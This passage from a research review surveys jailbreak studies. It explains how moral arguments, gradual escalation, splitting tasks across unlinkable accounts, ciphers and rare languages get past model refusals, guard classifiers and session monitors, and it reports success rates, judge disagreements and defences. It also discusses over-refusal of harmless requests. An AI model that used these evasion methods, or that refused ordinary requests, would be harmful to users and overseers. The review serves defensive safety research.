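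Their own defence, Ethical Reasoning Robustness (ERR), teaches a model to give one of two kinds of response. If practical help would cause harm, the model explains the ethical issues without giving instructions. Otherwise, it helps as usual. A small classifier, or gate, estimates early in the model's processing whether a prompt has a harmful purpose. The gate then controls a correction to the later layers:

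output = W₀x + (g + ε) × C(x)

Here W₀x is the layer's original output for input x, C(x) is the correction, g is the gate's estimate from 0 to 1, and ε is an optional minimum strength. If both g and ε are zero, the layer works as it did before. Chua and colleagues trained the gate and froze it before training the correction, because the system could otherwise have learned to keep the gate closed.

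ERR was tested on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A second version also trained on full TRIAL conversations. The table gives percentages. XSTest and FalseReject measure refusals of harmless requests, and MMLU measures general knowledge.

| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, ERR | Llama, ERR with conversations | Mistral, original | Mistral, ERR | Mistral, ERR with conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
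| ASR, TRIAL | 66 | 1 | 0 | 44 | 1 | 0 |
| ASR, persuasive prompts | 20 | 0 | 0 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 7 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Harmless requests refused, FalseReject | 42 | 60 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 22 |
| Correct answers, MMLU | 61 | 56 | 51 | 49 | 56 | 48 |

ERR almost eliminated successful TRIAL attacks on both models, partly because the researchers built the training examples from scenarios that TRIAL had generated. Persuasive prompts also succeeded less often, which is better evidence of a general improvement because those prompts came from a different method.

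Adding full conversations to the training reduced over-refusal of harmless requests on Llama to below its original level, but increased it on Mistral. Both versions still caused much less over-refusal than RATIONAL, the strictest alternative defence. RATIONAL reduced TRIAL's success on Llama to 3 percent, but the model then refused 77 percent of the harmless requests in another benchmark, PHTest, compared with 3 percent under ERR with full conversations.

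Chua and colleagues designed the gate to leave ordinary abilities untouched, but Llama's general knowledge score fell by 10 points in the version trained on conversations. Mistral's score on a programming test fell from 66 to about 52 percent with either version. The scores shouldn't have changed if the gate had closed completely on those questions and no minimum strength had applied. To use ERR on another model, developers must also examine its layers to find where the gate belongs, which makes the method harder to adopt.

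### Pressure without a moral record

*Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) tests models under time pressure, emotional distress, moral uncertainty, deception and conflicts of interest. None of these involves earlier good conduct, so the paper does not test moral licensing, though its title suggests it might. The tests begin with ordinary questions, such as how to settle a workplace dispute fairly, and add more pressure with each round. In one example, the user has five minutes to decide and is a close friend of a colleague involved in the dispute.

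All three models became less robust as the pressure increased. DeepSeek V3 declined fastest, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama 3 8B. Scores that began below about 0.4 tended to collapse under pressure, while those that began above about 0.7 mostly held. The results tables have symbols where the numbers should be, so the paper supports a ranking but gives little idea of how large the differences were.

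The scoring method also makes the results difficult to interpret. For each response, Jamshidi and colleagues calculated:

robustness = max(0, 1 − moral deviation + refusal)

The moral deviation measure combines toxic language with matches to 24 patterns of unsafe advice, and the refusal measure tracks standard refusal phrases. A model therefore gains points for refusing, even though many of the questions deserve an answer. Jamshidi and colleagues reply that constant refusal would show up in the overall distribution of scores. That may expose a model that always refuses, but it doesn't correct the score of one that is somewhat too cautious. They also report that responses with more reasoning were more robust, but they measured reasoning by counting connectives such as "because" and "therefore". Longer or more formal answers could score well without containing better reasoning.

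### Does a user's moral view sway a model?

A user who argues that an act is right also reveals which answer they want, so a model might accept the justification because it agrees with the argument or because it tends to agree with users. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, measured the tendency to agree with users in 48,000 simulated conversations.

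They began with 200 dilemmas in which reasonable people could disagree. Half concerned everyday life and half concerned choices that an AI agent might face. For each dilemma, they varied:

- the order of the arguments for and against
- whether both arguments arrived in one message or in separate turns
- whether the user favoured the act, opposed it or gave no view
- whether the user later added a relevant fact, an irrelevant remark or nothing

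They also repeated the additions in capital letters to make them seem more emotional, but this had no effect. A language model rated each response from −1, "definitely do not do it", to 1, "definitely do it". Its ratings exactly matched human ratings 86 percent of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 94 percent of the time.

The user's view had a small average effect. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale, while Claude Opus 4.6 showed no statistically significant shift. Some individual cases shifted by as much as 1.5 points. Models also used more language that justified the user's preference after the user had stated one. Tennant and colleagues use the term "moral deliberative sycophancy" for a model adjusting its reasons as well as its conclusion to suit the user.

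The order of the arguments often mattered more. Reversing it switched the recommendation between for and against in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. Models tended to favour the last argument, but this effect was significant only when the arguments arrived in separate turns. Splitting the arguments across turns reversed the recommendation in 10 to 24 percent of cases. Some reversals may be random, because commercial models can answer the same prompt differently even at their most predictable setting, and the researchers ran each conversation only once. But random variation wouldn't explain the consistent preference for the last argument.

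These findings suggest that red teams should control where a moral argument appears in a conversation. If an attack succeeds when the argument comes last, its position may have contributed as much as its content. The simulations can't establish this for harmful requests because they involved advice on open questions, where no answer was forbidden. They also tested stated opinions, such as "I think I should do this", rather than users' claims about their past good conduct.

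### Asking the model to write the excuse

Some users want the justification itself, as when an employee might ask a model to help defend a questionable decision. *Beyond Overt Harm* (Miller, Meservy and Hart, 2026) tested such requests with MoralRatBench, which is based on neutralization theory, a 1957 account by the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza of how people excuse conduct they would normally consider wrong.

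The benchmark combines 12 kinds of excuse, 20 workplace scenarios and five output formats, for a total of 1,200 two-turn cases per model. Another 40 control scenarios check whether models still help with ethical requests. Miller and colleagues found substantial differences among eight leading models. Some refused at first but complied in the second turn, and excuses in moral language were systematically harder to resist.

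The last result fits Chua and colleagues' claim that moral reasoning can weaken refusal, but the two studies measure different failures. In TRIAL, a moral argument helps the attacker obtain something harmful, whereas in MoralRatBench the argument itself is the harmful output, so a model could write a poor excuse for an expenses claim and still refuse to help with a weapon.

### How much of the evidence concerns licensing?

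None of the five studies measures whether a record of good conduct makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request. Only MoralLedger varies earlier good conduct, and it measures everyday choices by a fictional character. TRIAL tests whether a moral argument can get a model to give harmful help, and MoralRatBench tests whether a model will supply an excuse. The other two studies test pressure and stated opinions. The high success rates for moral justification therefore aren't evidence of licensing.

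A direct test would send the same harmful request after a good record and after a neutral one, then calculate:

licensing effect = ASR after a good record − ASR after a neutral record

A positive result would be consistent with licensing, and a negative result would suggest that good conduct makes refusal more likely. The test would need separate conditions for the user's record, the model's own conduct and a character's past. It would also need a control with pleasant but morally irrelevant events, since these changed some models' choices in MoralLedger. The good record shouldn't provide a legitimate reason for the request. For example, a user who claims to have spent years treating poisoning victims describes good conduct but also gives the model a reason to think that a question about poisons is professional.

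## What does dividing a request into small steps add?

Dividing a request into steps seems to weaken refusal more than extra attempts alone would, although most of the evidence comes from older models. It can also hide a harmful purpose from filters that read one message at a time. Two different techniques produce these effects, and a defence against one may do little against the other.

### Escalation and decomposition

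In gradual escalation, the attacker begins with harmless questions on a related subject and moves towards the forbidden request within one conversation. The attacker usually makes that request in the end, but by then it looks like a natural next step.

In decomposition, the attacker splits a harmful task into parts that a model would help anyone with, then combines the answers, so they never make the harmful request itself. The parts can look unrelated and can go to separate conversations, accounts or models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who runs a weak model on their own computer and has access to a stronger one with safeguards. The strong model answers the parts, and the weak model assembles the answers. A test of this attack is informative only if the task is too hard for the weak model alone, and the paper criticises existing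 datasets for being too easy.

Splitting a task can also improve the result, apart from any effect on safeguards. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-120b alone solved none of 12 tasks, and GPT-5.2 alone solved 44 percent. When the weaker model delegated parts to the stronger one, they solved 64 percent if the weaker model adapted its plan along the way, but only 28 percent if the plan was fixed in advance. These figures measure task completion, not detection by a monitor.

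Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks*, reviewed 45 multi-turn methods and sorted them along four dimensions, which can overlap:

- dialogue escalation: earlier turns prepare the ground for a later request
- strategy refinement: the attacker keeps the same aim but plans or revises the route towards it
- trajectory branching: the attacker explores several related conversations and uses one to guide another
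- session splitting: the attacker divides the aim among isolated conversations and combines the results elsewhere

An attacker who refines a strategy or explores branches may put the whole request into every message, so a "multi-turn" test can have a high success rate even if no request is divided into small steps. Li and colleagues classify dividing a request within one conversation as dialogue escalation, and dividing it across conversations as session splitting. They tested only escalation and strategy refinement, because they found no implementations of branching or session splitting that suited controlled tests. Attacks that coordinate several sessions are therefore the least studied, although they are probably the hardest to detect.

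### Is it a foot in the door?

In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that people who had agreed to a small request became more likely to agree to a larger one. In one experiment, householders who had agreed to a small road-safety request were much more willing to have a large, ugly sign on their lawn. A common explanation for this foot-in-the-door effect is that people infer from agreeing once that they are helpful, and then act accordingly.

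Gradual escalation follows the same pattern, and one of the best-known automated attacks is named after the effect. But if the human explanation also applies to models, a model should become less likely to refuse because it agreed earlier. Some evidence counts against this. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the earliest user messages from successful attacks and ran the rest in a new conversation. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get equally far. More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only their last message, so they worked even when the model had no earlier agreement to be consistent with.

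This doesn't rule out a foot-in-the-door effect, because neither attack method in this experiment relied specifically on small favours, and longer attacks usually needed some of their history.

A simpler explanation is that earlier turns change the text the model is continuing. They introduce a subject, set a cooperative tone and supply material the final request can refer to. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could put the same harmless material into a conversation once as the model's own answer and once as text from the user. If agreement matters, the model's own answer should weaken refusal more. MoralLedger ran a similar check on good deeds and found that who had done the deed made a reliable difference in only half of the models. Until someone runs the equivalent test on refusal, the term "foot in the door" only describes the pattern.

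### Two studies from 2024

For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, the data company Scale AI asked experienced red-teamers to hold conversations with four defended versions of Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried to elicit each harmful behaviour, working independently for at most 30 minutes each. Human reviewers and then GPT-4o checked the apparent successes.

Against three of the defences, people succeeded on 51.7, 75.4 and 87.9 percent of 240 behaviours, while six automated single-turn attacks, counted together, succeeded on 8.3, 10.0 and 68.3 percent. Automated attacks had a reported success rate of zero against the fourth defence, but people got past it 70.4 percent of the time. The successful attacks from the whole project are in a public dataset of 537 conversations containing 2,912 prompts.

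The study showed that a low score against automated attacks doesn't guarantee safety, but it can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of using human attackers, because only the humans had several turns. The researchers advise caution about comparing the two sets of rates.

Red Queen, another benchmark from 2024, combined 1,400 harmful aims with 40 conversation templates to produce 56,000 dialogues. When Song and colleagues built MultiBreak, they found that only 656 of the 1,400 aims were distinct. They also reran Red Queen and the human conversations on newer models, using Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as judges. On Llama 3.1 8B, both judges put Red Queen's attack success rate at 7 to 8 percent. On GPT-5, the rates for Red Queen and the human conversations were 0.9 and 8.7 percent according to Llama Guard, but 51.1 and 42.2 percent according to GPT-4o-mini.

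The judges' results differ too much for these figures to show how well GPT-5 resists the older attacks. Replaying a conversation is also a weaker attack than the original, in which the attacker could respond to what the model said.

### MultiBreak's rates and how to read them

To build MultiBreak, Song and colleagues collected harmful aims from 14 earlier datasets and trained three open models to write conversations about them. They tried each conversation on several open target models, kept those that succeeded in at least 75 percent of target-judge combinations, and used these to retrain the three models. MultiBreak covers 2,665 distinct aims. The user's messages are fixed in advance, regardless of the target's replies.

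The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. A conversation counts as a success if the attack works at least once in the stated number of trials.

| Target model | One trial, Llama Guard | One trial, GPT-4o-mini | Ten trials, Llama Guard | Ten trials, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 83.3 | 26.6 | 96.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 95.4 | 86.1 |
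| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7 | 69.6 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8 | 80.4 | 88.4 | 93.2 |

The judges differ by 57 points on the DeepSeek model, and human labels don't show which is more reliable in general. On that model, Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 77 percent of the time and the GPT judge only 13 percent, but Llama Guard also flagged 60 percent of the responses that people considered harmless. On GPT-4.1 mini, the GPT judge agreed with the human labels 91 percent of the time and Llama Guard 79 percent. The high rates for the two commercial models are therefore more credible than the exact figures for the small open ones.

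Keeping only successful conversations also raises all of these rates. When Song and colleagues had their trained writers produce conversations for 50 new harmful aims and kept the failures too, the attack success rate on three small open models was 15 to 21 percent. For GPT-5, they generated a separate set of 880 conversations, using an open OpenAI model as the practice target. The success rate was 32.4 percent when scored by Llama Guard and 54.9 percent when scored by GPT-4o-mini.

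Newer models vary widely in how often multi-turn attacks succeed against them. Wei, Lee and Erichson ran two existing attack methods for up to five turns on 159 behaviours from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The success rates were 13.8 and 8.2 percent on GPT-5.6 Luna, 23.9 and 11.3 percent on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 46.5 and 26.4 percent on Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 80.5 and 32.7 percent on an older model, Llama 3.3 70B. Multi-turn attacks still work on models from 2026, but on some of them much less often than the MultiBreak table might suggest.

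### Does a conversation only give more attempts?

A five-turn conversation gives the attacker five chances, so it should succeed more often than a single message even if small steps add nothing. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 86 percent over five turns and 35 percent in a single turn, but five independent attempts at 35 percent would succeed at least once about 88 percent of the time. Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so repetition would probably gain less than that. Even so, comparing five turns with one can't show that the conversation adds anything beyond repeated attempts.

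Li and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They compared a direct request, the same request repeated with minor rewording after each refusal, and gradual escalation. The repeated and escalating conversations were similar in length. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Target model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
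| DeepSeek V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repetition added 2 to 6 percentage points, and escalation beat repetition by 35 to 59 points. The last two columns should be close if more attempts alone explained the gain from escalation.

A second experiment kept the number of turns fixed and gave seven older open models preliminary questions that rose steadily in severity, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order. On Llama 3, the rising order succeeded 82 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for mild questions and 48 percent for random order. On Vicuna 7B, the rising order and mild questions each succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for random order. On Mistral, random order did as well as the rising order. So the arrangement of a conversation can matter even when its length stays the same, but a steady rise in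 severity doesn't always work better than both alternatives.

The first experiment may overstate the advantage of small steps, because the repeated requests all came in the same conversation, where the model could see that it had just refused. A model may well stay consistent with its own refusal, which would make repetition look weaker than it is. A better control would start a new conversation for each attempt and stop after the same total number of messages. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) partly does this by allowing its single-turn baselines a roughly comparable number of calls to the target model, but those baselines are different attack methods, so the comparison changes more than the number of turns.

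The other reason is the judge. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published multi-turn attacks under common conditions. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges and its own judge. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges, with no restart after a failure, and separately required three judges to agree that an attack had succeeded. The table gives the ASR on GPT-5 in percent.

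| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Ten exchanges, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Ten exchanges, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

With fewer attempts allowed, Chain of Attack's success rate fell by nearly 70 points, moving it from first place to third. Crescendo's rate did not fall and Foot-in-the-Door's fell only a little, so neither depends much on having many attempts. But Foot-in-the-Door lost most of its apparent success when other judges had to agree. On GPT-4o, its rate fell from 86.8 to 17.6 percent. The escalation in Li and colleagues' first experiment followed the Foot-in-the-Door method. If their judge was similarly lenient, much of the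 gap between escalation and repetition could come from responses that the judge counted as successes but that gave no real help.

Zhang and colleagues did not include a single-turn baseline, so their results don't show how much of the remaining success requires a conversation. Song and colleagues compared the two formats and found gains of up to 44.8 points for six-turn conversations, but different programs wrote the single-turn prompts and the conversations, and the largest gains come from the five categories in which the single-turn prompts had done worst. The comparison on 50 new aims is smaller but fairer, since it did not select conversations that had already succeeded. Plain single messages succeeded 8 to 14 percent of the time, and conversations of two to six turns succeeded 15 to 21 percent. The gain ranged from 3 to 13 points across models, and using more than six turns brought no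 consistent improvement.

Small steps probably add something beyond extra attempts, but estimates of the gain range from a few percentage points to more than fifty. The high estimates come from a comparison with repeated requests, which may have been an unfairly weak baseline. A conversation may also help partly because the attacker learns from the target's replies which final message to send. That would explain why Wei, Lee and Erichson could often drop the early messages once an attack had succeeded.

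### Why a filter can miss the whole

A filter that checks each message separately asks whether that message is harmful. In decomposition, the correct answer can be "no" every time. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, set this out formally. Let I be the set of pieces that a harmful task requires, and let C₁, C₂ and so on be the pieces that each answered request supplies. The attack succeeds when:

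I ⊆ C₁ ∪ C₂ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ

No single step contains the whole request, and ordinary users ask for the same pieces for legitimate reasons. Better filtering of individual messages can't solve the problem, because the information that makes the request harmful isn't in any one message.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) checks that subtasks look harmless on their own before using a task in its benchmark of attacks on AI agents. Its 253 harmful tasks have an average of six subtasks each. The researchers showed each subtask to three safety classifiers without the original task or the neighbouring subtasks, and compared the classifiers' labels with human ones on a sample of 150. Without such a check, a benchmark might contain openly harmful subtasks, and a simple filter would appear to handle decomposition well by catching them.

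Escalation is easier to detect late in a conversation than early. The last message may be plainly harmful, but it may also only ask the model to expand on an earlier answer, and then the request can't be understood without the previous turns. Judges who score red-team tests need those turns too, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model can refuse the final request after already giving away useful information. A judge who reads only the last reply would record that test as a successful defence.

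Li and colleagues conclude that what a defender needs to see depends on how the attacker has spread out the aim. The defender has to see the whole conversation to counter escalation, and connect related conversations to counter branching. Countering session splitting requires linking conversations that may have nothing visible in common.

### Defences that look at the whole session

A session-level defence keeps a record of the conversation and uses it to judge each new message. Song and colleagues used MultiBreak to test two defences designed for multi-turn attacks. NBF-LLM cut the ASR from 71.0 to 19.4 percent on GPT-4.1 mini and from 62.1 to 24.0 percent on Llama 3.1 8B. X-Boundary, which requires changes to the model itself, cut the ASR on Llama to 18.1 percent. Both worked much better on requests about hacking than on requests for high-risk professional advice, such as medical or financial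 guidance. These figures cover only attacks, so they don't measure whether the defences worsen responses in harmless conversations.

Such a defence also has to act at the right time. If it waits for certainty, the attacker may already have what they need, but if it acts on the first odd question, it will interrupt many innocent users. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) scores timing by requiring a monitor's flag to fall within a "harm window", so a monitor gains nothing by flagging as early as possible. In its harder test, every second request is harmless and unrelated, which dilutes the pattern the monitor has to find.

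Training a monitor of this kind may be easier than it first appears. TurnGate decides at each turn whether to let a conversation continue, and its developers trained each decision using rewards from all later turns. Wei, Lee and Erichson found that rewards from the current turn alone worked almost as well once they adjusted the threshold for blocking, though the monitor still has to read the earlier conversation.

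Monitoring can also slow responses. A monitor that reads only requests can run while the model processes the prompt, so users may not notice a delay. A monitor that also checks the answer must either hold the answer back until the check is finished or risk showing the user text that it later blocks.

### When the service cannot link the accounts

Session-level monitoring fails if the attacker spreads a task over several accounts. Suppose a task requires three pieces, and three accounts each ask for one. The accounts may belong to one person who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. The service receives the same requests in both cases, and Sun and colleagues prove that no analysis of those requests alone can tell the cases apart.

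The protection a defender can achieve then depends on how honest users behave. A request from a new account is a useful warning sign if most honest users who ask for these pieces have long-standing accounts. But if honest requests also come from new accounts, the defender has to treat honest users and attackers alike, and every increase in security blocks more innocent users. Even in the first case, the defender loses the advantage if attackers can retry after a block.

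To test the theory, Sun and colleagues built 91 tasks requiring 365 separate pieces, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. A defence could wrongly block at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. None of the ten policies they tried stopped the attacks within both limits. On types of task new to the defences, attacks succeeded at least 99 percent of the time on the first attempt and every time by the second.

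The limits may seem strict, but services handle a great deal of traffic. If m is the share of harmless requests that happen to ask for one of the pieces, the overall rate of wrongful blocking is:

m × (rate for matching requests) + (1 − m) × (rate for other requests)

With a million harmless requests and m at 2 percent, a policy exactly at both limits would block 200 matching requests and 4,900 others. A company could accept more wrongful blocks to get better protection, particularly on the most dangerous subjects. The results show that the extra wrongful blocks would add little protection when the defender can see only the requests.

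Sun and colleagues suggest getting information or control from elsewhere, by reliably linking identities, charging for new accounts, or limiting how people can use the answers. All three have drawbacks. For example, identity checks reduce privacy and exclude people who can't or won't provide documents, and fees are hardest on users with little money. The proof assumes that the attacker can keep the accounts unlinkable, which takes effort, and a careless attacker may fail. A monitor that connects accounts through timing, payment details or similar requests can still catch a careless attacker, even if it can't catch a careful one.

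## How effective is technical obfuscation?

Technical obfuscation works best on a model that can read a disguised request but hasn't learned to refuse it in that form. Translating a single request into a rare language often worked on chatbots in 2023 but now achieves little by itself. Ciphers remain a problem because many of the separate filters that screen requests can't decode them.

### Ways of disguising a request

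Character encodings and ciphers change the letters of a request. Some leave the text legible to a person, for example by swapping in similar-looking letters or adding invisible characters, while others make it unreadable until decoded. An attacker can also write the request as a programming task, so that the harmful content looks like data for a program to process.

A request translated into a language that is rare in safety training is still readable to anyone who speaks that language. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, count a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Kiswahili makes up 0.0095 percent.

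An attacker can replace the everyday terms for a harmful act with specialist or literary wording, such as mathematical notation or verse. Giarrusso and colleagues group rewording with encodings because both make a request less similar to the examples in safety training. Unlike an encoded request, however, a reworded one has no code for a defender to reverse.

### Why better models can be more or less vulnerable

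For any of these disguises to work, the target model must recover the meaning while the safeguards fail to act on it. The safeguards include the model's own trained refusal and any separate filter, or guard. The chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(model decodes the request) × P(no safeguard stops it | model decodes it)

As models improve, they decode more disguised requests, but they may also get better at recognising harm in what they decode. Suppose a weak model decodes 5 percent of disguised requests and complies with 90 percent of those, so the attack succeeds 4.5 percent of the time. If a stronger model decodes 80 percent and complies with half of those, the success rate rises to 40 percent. If a still stronger model decodes every request but complies with only 5 percent, the rate falls to 5 percent.

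There is good evidence for the rise. In the 2023 tests described earlier, GPT-4 complied with far more encoded requests than GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't read them. GPT-4's compliance is an example of mismatched generalisation. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that older and smaller commercial models produced mostly gibberish, so its attack needed a capable target. Weak decoding may also help explain why encoding and obfuscation succeeded only 9.4 percent of the time in the student challenge in Rome, where the target had 7 billion parameters.

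A model that decodes an obfuscated prompt well may still comply with it. In *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini decoded over 97 percent of the text in all but one cipher, yet about 81 percent of the harmful prompts succeeded at least once.

There is less evidence for the later fall. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) found that GPT-5 was the most resistant of the models it tested to mathematically worded requests, but still far from immune. No published study appears to follow one family of models through the whole rise and fall.

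A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised the harm. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes models that refuse before they have identified the task. Such a model would also refuse a harmless puzzle in the same encoding.

### Rare languages since 2023

Translation is the clearest sign that an obfuscation can stop working. *Minionese* (2026) cites earlier work by Deng and colleagues in which models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in widely used ones. In those tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful responses to 83.49 percent of requests in Kiswahili.

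Marx and Dunaiski tested prompts from the same dataset on seven later commercial models in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek V3 gave harmful responses more than 10 percent of the time, at 17.4 percent in isiZulu and 13.0 percent in Kiswahili. The test used only 47 prompts, chosen because they had come through machine translation well. Selecting prompts this way should have helped the attacker, so it is unlikely to explain the drop since 2023.

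The researchers also translated 55 multi-turn conversations from the Scale AI collection of successful human attacks. The average success rate fell from 72.7 percent in English to 69.4 percent in Afrikaans, 62.3 percent in Kiswahili, 49.1 percent in isiZulu and 45.7 percent in isiXhosa. The models gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa, and success rates closely followed translation quality.

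Marx and Dunaiski, who tested seven models that are now old, conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, success rates rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in three of the African languages and by 1 point in Kiswahili. But people also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed, so much of the gain probably came from adapting to the model's replies.

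### Did the safeguard read the request?

A disguised request may get through because the safeguard couldn't decode it, or because the safeguard decoded it but didn't block it. These failures need different fixes. Training on more examples of refusal can help a safeguard block harmful requests that it already detects, but it won't help if the safeguard can't decode the text.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that safety failures in rare languages occur when a model internally represents a request as harmful but does not refuse it. The paper studied three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models may work differently.

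In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same distinction in two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They gave each guard 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, in plain text and in 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher. The language model underlying one guard couldn't decode 12 of the 19 encodings at all, and the model underlying the other couldn't decode 14, which suggests that many of the prompts went unread.

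The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to detect harm from a guard's internal activity on plain prompts, then applied it unchanged to the encoded prompts. Llama Guard's probe flagged 77 percent of the prompts in one cipher as harmful, although the guard blocked none of them. The probe was probably responding to some surface feature of the prompts rather than to their harmful meaning, because Llama Guard's underlying model couldn't decode that cipher.

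After stricter controls, Zhang and colleagues trusted their probe on only three encodings for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard. The one clear case of failing to act involved invisible characters, where the guards appeared to recognise the harm but still passed 8 and 7 of the 100 harmful prompts as safe. The researchers treat the ciphers as unmeasured because a different kind of probe might find content that theirs missed.

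A guard's success on one encoding also doesn't reliably predict its success on another. When the harmful prompts used extra-wide versions of ordinary letters, Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 and WildGuard blocked none. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) found similar unevenness in newer moderation systems. One of them, JEV, was the only system with a failure rate of zero on look-alike letters, but it missed about a tenth of requests in two other simple encodings.

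### The jailbreak tax

Even if every safeguard fails, the attacker may get a poor answer. A model that has to decode a request while it works on the task can lose track of the task, or misread it. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) ÷ normal accuracy

Normal accuracy is the model's score when it has no reason to refuse, and the jailbroken score counts only the cases where the attack got an answer.

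Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes rare expertise. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. For example, they trained a model to refuse school mathematics questions, then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get it to answer.

Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9 percent of the school problems. Under the most damaging attack, in which another language model rewrote the prompt, its accuracy fell by a relative 91 percent, to about 8 percent. On the hardest competition problems, it lost more than 40 percent of its accuracy under an attack that used translation. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, so getting past a refusal doesn't by itself make the answer worse.

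The tax matters because an attack success rate (ASR) can count a wrong answer as a success. Suppose a model normally gets 90 percent of answers right. An attack with an ASR of 80 percent and a tax of 50 percent yields a correct answer 36 percent of the time. An attack with an ASR of 50 percent and no tax yields a correct answer 45 percent of the time, so it is more dangerous despite its lower ASR. Such reversals are plausible, since Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax.

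### Do stronger models pay less?

In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, by Zhu, Wang and two other Anthropic researchers, challenged the idea that jailbreaks reduce a model's capabilities enough to protect the public. The study measured the loss on newer models and with many more ciphers.

| | Nikolić and colleagues (2025) | Zhu and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
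| Models | Llama 3.1 in three sizes, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 |
| Attacks | 8, including translation and rewriting | 28, of which 19 use ciphers |
| Questions | Mathematics and biosecurity | Five sets of science questions, mainly biology |
| Share of accuracy lost | From almost none to 92%, depending on the attack | On average 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting |
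| Effect of a stronger model | No reduction | Smaller loss |

Average accuracy fell by 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 and 7.1 points for Opus 4.6. Under attack, Opus 4.6 still scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 did normally, and on four of them it came within a few points of Opus 4.5's normal score.

Better decoding explains part of the improvement. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models and found that decoding a cipher correctly correlated strongly (0.79) with answering the question correctly. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

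This may also explain why the two studies disagree about stronger models. A more capable model can recover a question from a cipher, because the cipher preserves all the information, but greater capability may not help if an attacker's rewriting has muddled the question. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, but it may not always have done so.

The models lost more accuracy on questions that need several steps of reasoning. They lost 12.0 percent of their accuracy on the biology part of WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction that depends mostly on recall in this part, and 21.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The other benchmarks were ProtocolQA and CloningScenarios, which concern laboratory work, and the text questions from a virology test. The researchers call the link to reasoning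 suggestive because there were only five benchmarks and they differ in many ways. In a preliminary test on a longer task, with a version of Opus 4.6 acting as an agent, the average loss was 40 percent.

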